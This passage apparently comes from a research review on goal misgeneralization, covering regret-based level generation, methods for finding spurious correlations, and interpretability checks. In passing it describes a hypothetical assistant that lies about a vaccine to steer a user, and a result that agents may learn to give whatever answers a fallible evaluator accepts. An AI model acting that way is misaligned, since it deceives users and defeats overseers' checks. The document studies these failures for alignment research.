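The second theorem nearly restates its premise, since a policy with little regret in every level must have little regret in the levels it meets later. The hard part is satisfying the premise. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.02 can't fail completely in any solvable level where success is worth more than 0.02. Coming within 0.02 of the best average return doesn't ensure this, because the policy can still fail completely in 2% of levels. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the bound on regret weakens from ε to ε + δ. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

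Another version of the guarantee treats training as a game between the agent and the adversary. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the result that the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. No known algorithm is guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

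### How the adversary finds high-regret levels

*Prioritized level replay* keeps a store of levels, 4,096 of them in these experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version that alternates at random between two steps:

1. **Search.** Draw a new batch of levels from the generator, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret in each. A new level enters the store if its regret is higher than that of a level already there.
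2. **Replay.** Draw levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, train the agent on them and update the estimates.

This method can replay useful levels but can't create new ones. *ACCEL* adds a step that makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just replayed, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point. It keeps the altered levels that have high regret, so one useful level can lead to many others.

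Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two estimators. The *max-latest* estimator subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The *oracle-latest* estimator instead subtracts the latest average return from the true maximum, which a separate program calculates. In a simple maze, the program finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the maximum is γ^(d−1).

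The oracle-latest and max-latest estimates can differ widely for a building with an unmarked exit. Suppose the best possible return in the building is 0.9 and the agent currently averages 0.05. The oracle-latest estimate is 0.85. If the agent once got out by chance and earned 0.8, the max-latest estimate is 0.75, and the building stays in the store. If the agent has never got out, its best and latest returns are both zero, so the max-latest estimate is zero, the same as for a building with no exit.

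### What happened in the mazes

The researchers built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In the corner maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the dish maze, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and taking either one ends the episode. In the keys and chests maze, most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, and then played 256 distinguishing levels. The researchers confirmed that failing agents still did well in ordinary levels and still reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so these agents had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill.

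Domain randomization, which here means training on the fixed mixture, needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but 1% was enough in the dish maze. When a few percent of the corner maze levels were distinguishing, the agents gave up a few percent of the available reward, and training did not correct them. The slack ε in real training can therefore evidently be large.

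In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. The algorithm and number of steps were the same as in the corner maze, and the networks were similar, so the difference probably comes from the games. A mouse heading for a corner is less likely to come across the reward than a character running right.

In the dish maze, the required share also depended on how prominent the cue was. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, normally one for each kind of object, but the researchers gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one. When the dish also had one grid, even randomization mostly worked at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. A generator that draws large, bright exit signs may need more exceptions than one that draws small ones.

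More training helped randomization a little. In the dish maze with α = 0.1%, agents trained with randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1% of fresh levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust and avoided goal misgeneralization in all three mazes at every positive share tested. Under the paper's settings, an ACCEL run in the corner maze draws roughly 1.6 million fresh levels, so at a share of 1 in 100,000 only about 16 would be distinguishing, and keeping and copying those was enough to avoid goal misgeneralization.

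The researchers took a single corner maze, moved the cheese to 122 different squares and tested one agent from each training method on all of them. Even some agents from the stronger methods failed to collect the cheese from certain squares.

ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than randomization in the keys and chests environment. Distinguishing levels there contain few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return in one by chance. The highest return so far is well below the true maximum, which makes the estimator underestimate the agent's regret. The adversary therefore chooses other levels, and ACCEL makes this worse by filling its store with modified copies of them. Level replay with the same estimator was less affected.

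The oracle avoids this bias, but its calculation requires knowing the whole game. For each level in keys and chests, the researchers' program compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests, and nobody has such a program for a photorealistic office.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return would avoid the need to estimate the maximum return, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the store filled with impossible levels. In the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of stored levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The agents learned nothing from these levels because they could earn no reward there, and they then did badly even in ordinary mazes.

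### If the generator never makes the exception

At α = 0, level replay has nothing to find. ACCEL can still succeed if one of its edits turns an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so it could only copy distinguishing levels that already existed. The researchers then tried three other sets of edits:

- One always ended by placing the cheese again, at random in a share α of cases and in the corner otherwise. This did worse than the original edits, because a copy of a useful level usually went back to having its cheese in the corner.
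- Another mixed such edits with the original ones, and its results fell between the two.
- The last always ended by moving the cheese to a random square. This variant filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimator.

The designer can use the last set without knowing that the corner is a proxy, but someone has to allow edits to move the cheese. For the exit-finding agent, edits would have to be able to move or remove signs. This is a weaker requirement than listing suspicious features, because the adversary can try many edits and keep those that cause regret. But if no edit changes the signs, the adversary may move furniture indefinitely without exposing the problem.

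Levels that only partly break the correlation can also help. In another test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner. Randomization failed for every size of region, while the regret-based methods increased the share of these levels and in some cases taught the agent to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

A language model that writes levels as code could make broad edits, since it can rewrite any line. But its edits would also reflect its usual patterns, so it might move the key from the vault to a different vault. A video-trained world model accepts a prompt and, in some cases, typed changes to a running scene. "Remove the sign" could serve as an edit if the model removes the sign and leaves the exit in place.

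Searching for rare levels in a world model also takes a lot of computation. The small mazes run thousands of times faster than real time, but a regret-based run still took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, twice as long as randomization. Playing 1.6 million generated worlds for a minute each in real time would take about three years on one copy of the model, or about a day on a thousand copies.

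Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system makes a better adversary. It could design exceptions that random edits would hardly ever produce. But a better adversary will still be limited by the generator it works with, and it will also be better at finding errors in the reward.

### If the reward or the estimate is wrong

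The theorems assume that the reward favours the intended goal in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in these rare cases. In generated video, another model often has to judge success. If that model mistook signs for exits, the adversary would choose worlds that train the agent to seek signs.

The judge from the earlier example rewards signs without exits more often than exits without signs. If the sign and the exit are apart in 1.2% of levels, the sign-seeking agent has an average advantage of 0.0024. An adversary that raised the share of such levels to half would multiply this advantage by about 40, making the wrong goal much easier to learn than under plain randomization.

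False dynamics cause a similar problem for the max-latest estimator. If a glitch once let an agent pass through a wall, that attempt may have earned its highest return in the level. The agent's estimated regret then stays high until it can pass through the wall again, so the adversary keeps sending it back to that level.

A world model also makes it harder to define a level. A maze program can rebuild the same maze exactly, but Genie 3 has no map. If the agent starts again from the same opening frame, the exit might be around a different corner or have a sign it lacked before. The agent's highest return so far would then come from one building and be compared with a latest average from several others. An adversary could reduce this problem by fixing the model's random choices, but the agent's movements would still change what the model generates.

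### Level replay in a learned world model

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combined level replay with a learned world model in *Imagined Autocurricula*. For each of seven Procgen games, including CoinRun and Maze, they recorded a million steps by expert, half-trained and random players in 200 levels. They then trained a diffusion model to predict the next frame from the previous four frames and actions, and another network to predict the reward and the end of the episode.

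The agent trained entirely on these predictions. Half the time, it started from a random recorded state and continued for a random length of between 5 and 22 steps. Otherwise, it replayed a starting state and length from a store of high-scoring ones. The researchers tested the agents in the real games, on levels absent from the recordings. The table gives average returns over three training runs for four of the games:

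| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random starts | World model, prioritized starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |

Prioritizing the starts improved results in all seven games. This is evidence that level replay can make training more effective even when a neural network generates every frame and predicts every reward.

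The experiment measured transfer to new levels and did not test which goal the agents had learned. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of the test levels too, so an agent that ignores it can score just as well. The adversary could not have exposed such an agent, because it chose only where the agent started and how long it played. It could not move the coin, which was at the end of every recorded level.

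The priority score might also miss such levels if they existed. Regret compares the agent with the best policy, while Güzel and colleagues add up the moments when events turned out better than the critic had estimated. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin and finds nothing at the wall does worse than the critic estimated, and the formula replaces negative errors with zero. A level with the coin directly in the agent's path could score highly, but running right earns the reward there as well. This follows from the formula and from what Langosco and colleagues found in the critic of a CoinRun agent, but nobody appears to have tested it in this system. Moving the coin for agents trained in this way would take fairly little work, since the code and the game already exist.

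### Levels that cannot teach the agent anything

The proof of the second theorem assumes the agent can observe the whole level. But the exit-finding agent sees only what is in front of it, so even the best policy will sometimes guess wrong, which leaves some *irreducible regret*.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes the resulting problem, *regret stagnation*. In one example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal hidden in one arm. The agent earns 1 for choosing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one, with nothing to indicate which is right. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a policy that happened to choose the right arm would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and can't fall. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9 and practice would reduce it. An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing the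 T-mazes.

In goal misgeneralization, the adversary may therefore never reach the levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the irreducible regret under the worst mixture of levels minus the irreducible regret in deployment. Suppose some generated buildings force the agent to guess and lose 0.4 on average, and real buildings never do. The agent could then lose 0.4 + ε in real buildings by following signs and still satisfy the minimax objective.

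Beukman and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReMiDi, that works in rounds:

1. Train against a regret-maximizing adversary for a fixed time.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour for every history of observations that could occur in the levels chosen so far.
3. Start a new adversary that may choose only levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and train the rest of the agent's behaviour on those.
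4. Repeat with the levels that remain.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the agent provably keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and its worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next.

In one test, the agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the answer and others hid it, with rewards ten times as large when it was hidden. Ordinary level replay trained almost entirely on levels that hid the answer. Its agent guessed at random on those levels, which was the best possible strategy, but failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent did equally well when the answer was hidden and always pulled the right lever when it was visible. In a simulated walking task with a robot called Half-Cheetah, ReMiDi scored 321, compared with −19 for ordinary level replay.

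Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to produce irreducible regret, and they note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Generated buildings might cause more of it, because the agent sees only a small part of each one. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier level, which the researchers could calculate exactly in their tasks. A world model never generates quite the same frames twice, so the check would need a measure of similarity, and that measure would have to distinguish a building with a sign from one without.

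### Levels the agent sometimes solves

Regret estimates are unreliable enough that some researchers now use another score. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over the agent's success rates. MaxMC, which is like max-latest but subtracts the critic's estimate instead of the measured return, correlated slightly with the success rate, p, but not with learnability, p(1 − p). The other estimate, which adds up positive surprises, correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also favoured levels the agent had already mastered.

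The researchers suspect the critic is the cause, because it has to estimate future rewards from a very limited view. Max-latest avoids this source of error, but it still depends on the agent having done well in the level at least once.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, typically plays 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and trains on a mixture of these and fresh random levels. They reason that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. When Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on its own worst solvable levels, agents trained this way did better in four domains than those trained with level replay or ACCEL. In the single-robot version of the navigation task, choosing levels by 1 − p worked about as well, but only after the researchers removed the unsolvable levels. For that task, the results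 support training on high-regret levels but not relying on the usual estimates of regret.

Much of the 2026 work follows this approach. Mitsides and colleagues choose levels by learnability because exact regret is intractable in complex games. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks, uses Sampling for Learnability as the starting code for its environment design tasks.

Learnability may be less suitable for correcting a goal. With α = 0.012, about 60 of 5,000 sampled buildings have an unmarked exit. Suppose a sign-seeking agent solves 97% of ordinary buildings, which gives them a learnability score of about 0.03. If it wanders out of 10% of the unmarked buildings, their score is 0.09, and all 60 are among the 1,000 selected. They then make up 6% of the selected levels, five times their share in the generator. If the agent gets out of only 2% of them, their score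 is 0.02 and ordinary buildings fill all 1,000 places, even though true regret on the unmarked buildings would be 0.98 if every building is solvable. The more consistently the agent follows signs, the less likely this method is to correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The score also treats each attempt as either a success or a failure, so it would need adapting for keys and chests, where the agent can open every chest and still waste time on keys. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return for such tasks. But if an agent made the same detour in every attempt, its return would vary little, and those levels would score low even though the agent could still improve on them.

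### When no available world separates the goals

Some situations that would distinguish the intended goal from the learned one may not arise until after deployment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that schedules meetings and has learned to book restaurants. It keeps booking them when a restaurant meal could make the user ill, and lies about a vaccine to persuade the user to go. If illness had never affected a meeting during training, selecting among the training situations could not have revealed the problem.

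Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such cases need other methods, and cite Trinh and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help. The supervisor's answer can replace the missing training signal, but it takes someone's time, and the agent has to recognize when to ask. In CoinRun, agents asked too late when the trigger was based on their internal state, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the strategy for asking must suit the algorithm that trained the agent.

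The same delay could affect the exit-finding agent. A lobby without a green sign looks much like any other lobby, so the agent might ask for help only after searching several floors. A pharmacy's green cross would be worse, because a sign-seeking agent would see a familiar situation with an obvious next step. A trigger that doesn't depend on the agent noticing something unfamiliar, such as a spot check after every hundredth door, would catch some of these cases, but it would also interrupt the agent many times when nothing was wrong.

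## Can spurious correlations be found without labels or human review?

After training the exit-finding agent, a designer already has a record of its path and reward in each of thousands of levels. If a few of those levels contain an unmarked exit, an algorithm might be able to pick them out without being told to look at signs. Most methods that attempt this come from image classification. On standard benchmarks, the best of them now do about as well as methods that receive *group labels*, annotations marking which examples carry a spurious feature. But these label-free methods need data that includes exceptions to the correlation, and some basis for deciding which feature is the spurious one.

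Two benchmarks appear in most of this work. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, each showing a land bird or a water bird pasted onto a land or water background. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the images, and only 56 show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to say whether the person is blond, and blond men make up about 0.9% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group it classifies least well. After ordinary training, a network classifies 97.3% of all Waterbirds images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is only 72.6%, on water birds on land. On CelebA, it classifies 95.6% of all images correctly but only 47.2% of blond men, the worst group.

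### Finding the exceptions in existing data

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own mistakes to find the exceptions. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time, so that it learns the easy pattern but does not memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times and includes every other example once.

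On Waterbirds, the collected mistakes included 87.5% of the water birds on land. Water birds on land made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training image, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. The mistakes also included many water birds on water. When the researchers removed these, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so JTT was partly compensating for the rarity of water birds in general.

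An agent's failed levels could be used in the same way. Suppose, as before, that one exit in a thousand has no sign and that the agent fails in 3% of levels for unrelated reasons. Even if it fails at every unmarked exit, levels with unmarked exits make up only about 3% of its failures. Repeating each failed level 50 times would still raise the share of unmarked exits in the training set to about 2%, which was enough in CoinRun. Prioritized level replay has a similar effect, but it works during training and uses regret instead of failures.

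Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for hidden groups in a network's internal features. Their method, GEORGE, trains an ordinary model and clusters the examples in each class by their activations in the second-to-last layer, choosing the number of clusters automatically. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters in place of group labels. The researchers reason that a network must treat two groups alike if their features are the same, so a large accuracy gap between groups implies that their features are at least partly separable.

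GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, but only from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Clustering features from a large pretrained image model instead raised the CelebA figure to 87.3% but made results worse on the other datasets. In 70% of runs on a set of skin photographs, GEORGE also found a group that was not marked in the labels: benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The original model did worse on such lesions than it did overall.

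A third method, EIIL, searches for a division of the data in which a model's predictions stop being reliable. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the condition

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂].

Here Φ(x) is what the model extracts from input x, y is the right answer, and e₁ and e₂ are two environments. The condition says that the same extracted feature should predict the same answer in both. EIIL proceeds as follows:

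1. Train an ordinary reference model and keep it fixed.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to e₁ or e₂, and adjust these probabilities so that the reference model violates the condition as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model that has to work in both environments.

If the reference model predicts an exit wherever it sees a green light, the worst division puts the scenes where light and exit agree into e₁ and the others into e₂. A green light then means "exit" in one environment and "no exit" in the other, so the new model has to predict exits from another feature. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

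EIIL depends on its reference model learning the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits by changing how often the training labels were wrong. When many labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape, so the reference model used colour and EIIL corrected this error. When few were wrong, the reference model used shape, as intended, and EIIL did badly. A method of this kind could therefore make an agent worse if the agent had already learned to seek exits.

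### Group labels in the validation set

JTT trains without group labels, but the researchers needed them to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. They picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, a separate set of examples for comparing versions of a model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

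JTT still reached 86.9% with labels for only a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 photographs. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups. For example, a designer would already have to know that green signs correlate with exits before asking an assistant to label 119 offices by whether the exit has one.

This dependence is common enough that researchers now classify methods by it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and EIIL as using group labels for validation, and GEORGE as using none. GEORGE selects its model by accuracy on the worst cluster. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group information to select the final version of every method it compares, including those that train without it. It does this to compare them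 on equal terms, but a designer without labels should expect lower scores.

An unlabelled validation set can also help. The Waterbirds validation set contains a larger share of exceptions than the training set, and Sohoni and colleagues normally reweighted it to match. When they left it unweighted, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. The exit-finding agent's designer could not get this benefit from new levels made by the same generator, because exceptions would be about as rare in them as in the training levels.

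### The strongest methods of 2026

The highest scores without group labels come from CHORD, a method that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, built on the idea that one network may separate groups that another mixes together:

1. Several pretrained networks, along with the model that needs correcting, each divide every class into typical examples and outliers. An outlier's features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own.
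2. For each division, CHORD shrinks the features of the original model that differ between the typical examples and the outliers. It then checks which of the original model's outliers move back to their own class.
3. It retrains the model's last layer, drawing half of each batch from these recovered examples.

CHORD reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO on both. On a set of emotional speech recordings, it improved worst-group accuracy whether the researchers grouped speakers by sex, race, age (divided in two different ways), or sex and race together. This consistency matters to a designer who doesn't know which feature to worry about.

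Two details affect how far these results might carry over to generated worlds. First, CHORD finds the exceptions and retrains the last layer on the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set has extra exceptions, while CelebA's resembles its training set, so the CelebA result is better evidence. Second, much of the improvement came from the pretrained networks. When Li and colleagues replaced the groups those networks had divided CelebA into with random groups of the same size, the score fell from 89.1% to 75.3%. The method therefore relied partly on outside information, which the networks had learned from other data.

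*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also reports a high score on Waterbirds without group labels, 89.3% versus 90.9% with labels. Its method requires the validation examples to be representative of the test examples.

The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) doesn't require choosing when to stop training the first model. A fully trained network classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule but fits each exception individually, so its predictions on exceptions change more easily. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and looks for predictions that flip. This needs two passes through the network per image and no group labels at any stage.

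| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | For choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| JTT | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Kumar's method | None | 80.8% | Not reported |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | For training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the papers report different Waterbirds scores for ordinary training, from 57.3% to 72.6%. All the rows also describe classifiers. An agent's record is harder to use because a failed attempt doesn't show which of the agent's many decisions was wrong.

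### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that examples and their right answers are not enough to identify the intended feature. In their example, two features predict a yes-or-no answer. One is the shape of a digit and the other is its colour. The data come from two environments in equal parts, but nobody recorded which example came from which. The table shows how often each feature gives the right answer under two possible explanations of the same data:

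| Intended feature | Shape, environment 1 | Shape, environment 2 | Colour, environment 1 | Colour, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The intended feature is the one that is equally reliable in every environment. Once the environments are mixed, both explanations produce identical data. Shape and colour are both right in 63.75% of examples, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the mixture must give the same answer under both explanations, so it will be wrong under one of them.

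Lin and colleagues then built both datasets. EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the intended feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method that was given the environments scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. Their theorem extends the example to any mixed dataset of this kind, showing that a different process could produce the same data with at least one of the spurious features as an intended one.

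Methods such as JTT and EIIL succeed on benchmarks because they add an assumption, usually that the feature a network learns first is the wrong one. This is true of backgrounds in Waterbirds, but it would be false if doors were the intended goal and the agent found them easier to recognize than signs.

The exit-finding agent's designer may have better grounds for an assumption. If the reward is always correct, reaching the exit accounts for every reward in the record, and a single reward at an exit without a sign shows that reaching a sign doesn't account for them all. This reasoning fails if a model judges success and sometimes makes mistakes, or if every exit has a sign.

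If exits and green signs are perfectly correlated, a designer who wants the agent to reach exits and another who wants it to reach green signs will produce identical levels and rewards when they use the same generator. An algorithm that receives only the levels and rewards therefore cannot respond differently to the two designers. If it names the exit as the goal with probability p and the sign otherwise, it fails the sign designer with probability p and the exit designer with probability 1 − p. It therefore fails one of them at least half the time, however many levels it has.

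Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about what training can produce. Their main subject is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. One lemma applies to goals in general and has three premises:

1. The training worlds are ambiguous between the intended goal U and another goal Ũ. In every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
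2. The goals diverge elsewhere. In at least one other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, so it may produce any of them.

An agent that pursues Ũ optimally everywhere does perfectly in training, because both goals have the same optimal policies there. An indifferent method may therefore produce this agent, which then does very badly where the goals diverge.

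The ambiguity premise fails if even one kind of level separates the optimal policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers the more usual case, in which such levels exist but training stops short of the optimum. Indifference is the least realistic premise. Brown and Young could predict much of what their agents preferred from the agents' training history, so real training methods favour some goals over others. That helps only if they favour the intended goal, which the agent's behaviour in training can't confirm. The lemma also doesn't establish how likely the wrong goal is.

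Friedl and colleagues apply the argument to a fallible evaluator. If the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some other situation, an indifferent method may produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will give the answers it would accept. A model that mislabels green signs as exits makes predictable mistakes of this kind.

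### Outside information that can settle it

The remedy in *ZIN* is to record something else about each example, Z, and use it to divide the data into environments. With X_v for the intended features and X_s for any spurious one, Z has to meet two conditions:

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ,

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for at least one division ρ.

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y. In the exit example, Z could be the country named in the prompt. The first condition then holds if the country gives no further information about where the reward is once the agent knows which door is the exit. The second holds if green signs mark exits more reliably in some countries than in others. Lin and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, their method finds the intended features if both conditions hold and can fail if either does not.

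They tested it on a version of CelebA in which smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test condition. Dividing the data by seven other attributes, such as age and glasses, raised this to 67.3%, while using only one of the seven made no difference. A method given each person's gender scored 75.0%. Another test was to identify land types from satellite data on an unfamiliar continent. Location worked better as Z than climate did, because climate helps to predict land type and so breaks the first condition.

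Designers can easily record this kind of information for generated levels by storing the prompt, the random seed and the generator version. But if every prompt and every version puts a green sign over every exit, no way of dividing the levels will reveal that the correlation between sign and exit is spurious.

### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Unlabelled examples from new worlds can also help, if the goals come apart in them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used this approach to correct a CoinRun agent. They call it *concept extrapolation*, meaning that an agent extends what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations:

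1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and learns which situations give a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward information there.
3. An algorithm called ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
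4. A person looks at a high-scoring image for each candidate and chooses one.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. For comparison, they wrote a player that ignores the coin and switches at random between three rightward moves.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
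|---|---|
| Scripted player | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59.13% was only 3.63 points better than the score of a scripted player that ignores the coin. Avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, so the score may not show partial success. The ACE agent beat the scripted player by 16.20 points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed.

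The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the paper does not separate deaths from wrong choices. The agent had also practised in the new levels, while the standard agent had not. Training another agent in those levels to reach the right-hand end would have shown how much the practice contributed to the result. ACE is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

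Concept extrapolation reduces what a designer has to supply, but it does not get around the impossibility results, because it used 50 new levels in which somebody had already moved the coin. For the exit-finding agent, unlabelled video from real buildings might be enough if some of it shows exits without green signs or green lights without exits.

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, a method for classifiers, works in a similar way. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, one network has several outputs, or heads, and training penalizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data. In outline, it minimizes

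Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σ_{i<j} I(fᵢ(x); fⱼ(x)).

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on labelled examples, I measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. All the heads learn to fit the labelled data but are pushed to disagree on other data. One head might learn to recognize exits by the door and another by the green light, and their predictions would then differ on unlabelled footage of a pharmacy.

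Someone still has to choose a head. Choosing between two takes one yes-or-no answer, which is far less work than labelling a dataset. But the intended goal has to be among the candidates. If one head follows the colour of the sign and the other its shape, neither choice will produce an agent that looks for doors.

The ACE agent that averaged both candidates did not require such a choice. Averaging worked fairly well in CoinRun because a character can get the coin and then reach the end of the level. It would also make the exit-finding agent visit green lights as well as exits, which could be dangerous in a fire.

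### Looking inside the agent

Friedl and colleagues' conclusion applies to training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. Two agents that behave identically in training can still differ internally, so inspecting an agent's network might reveal which goal it learned.

*Attribution* estimates how much each part of an image, or each internal feature, contributes to a network's output. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) applied it to a CoinRun agent and found internal features that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles. When they edited the network to make it blind to one type of obstacle, the agent failed at those obstacles more often. They also found that training on more varied levels produced internal features that were easier to interpret. This is discouraging for a search for spurious correlations, because those correlations involve features of the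 levels that did not vary independently.

Finding a coin detector in an agent does not show that the agent seeks coins. Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that detected the cheese even when walking past it. Attribution to the critic can also mislead, because the critic and the actor in CoinRun learned different things.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) made the agent itself easier to interpret by requiring it to base its decisions on a list of understandable concepts, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. In the video game Pong, this revealed an agent that followed its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent tracks the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the right height. Pong is one of the most widely studied games in the field, but high scores had hidden the problem.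 The same approach could reveal that an agent relies on green signs, as long as signs are on the list of concepts. A person would still have to recognize the reliance as a mistake.

Software can also turn attribution maps into group labels. One technique, SpRAy, groups images by the regions a network relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) supplied SpRAy's labels to four correction methods and found that the methods generally scored lower than with true labels. Some results also fluctuated, probably because the validation sets had only two examples in each minority group, so a group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

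### A model as the reviewer

A designer could ask a vision-language model to describe every level and then count which words accompany the reward. Li and colleagues tried a related idea on the CelebA portraits. A model captioned the portraits, and CHORD looked for outliers using a language model's features of those captions. This raised worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points over using the original model's features alone. Adding any one of six pretrained image networks raised it by 2 to 3.5 points, so the captions seem to have left out something useful.

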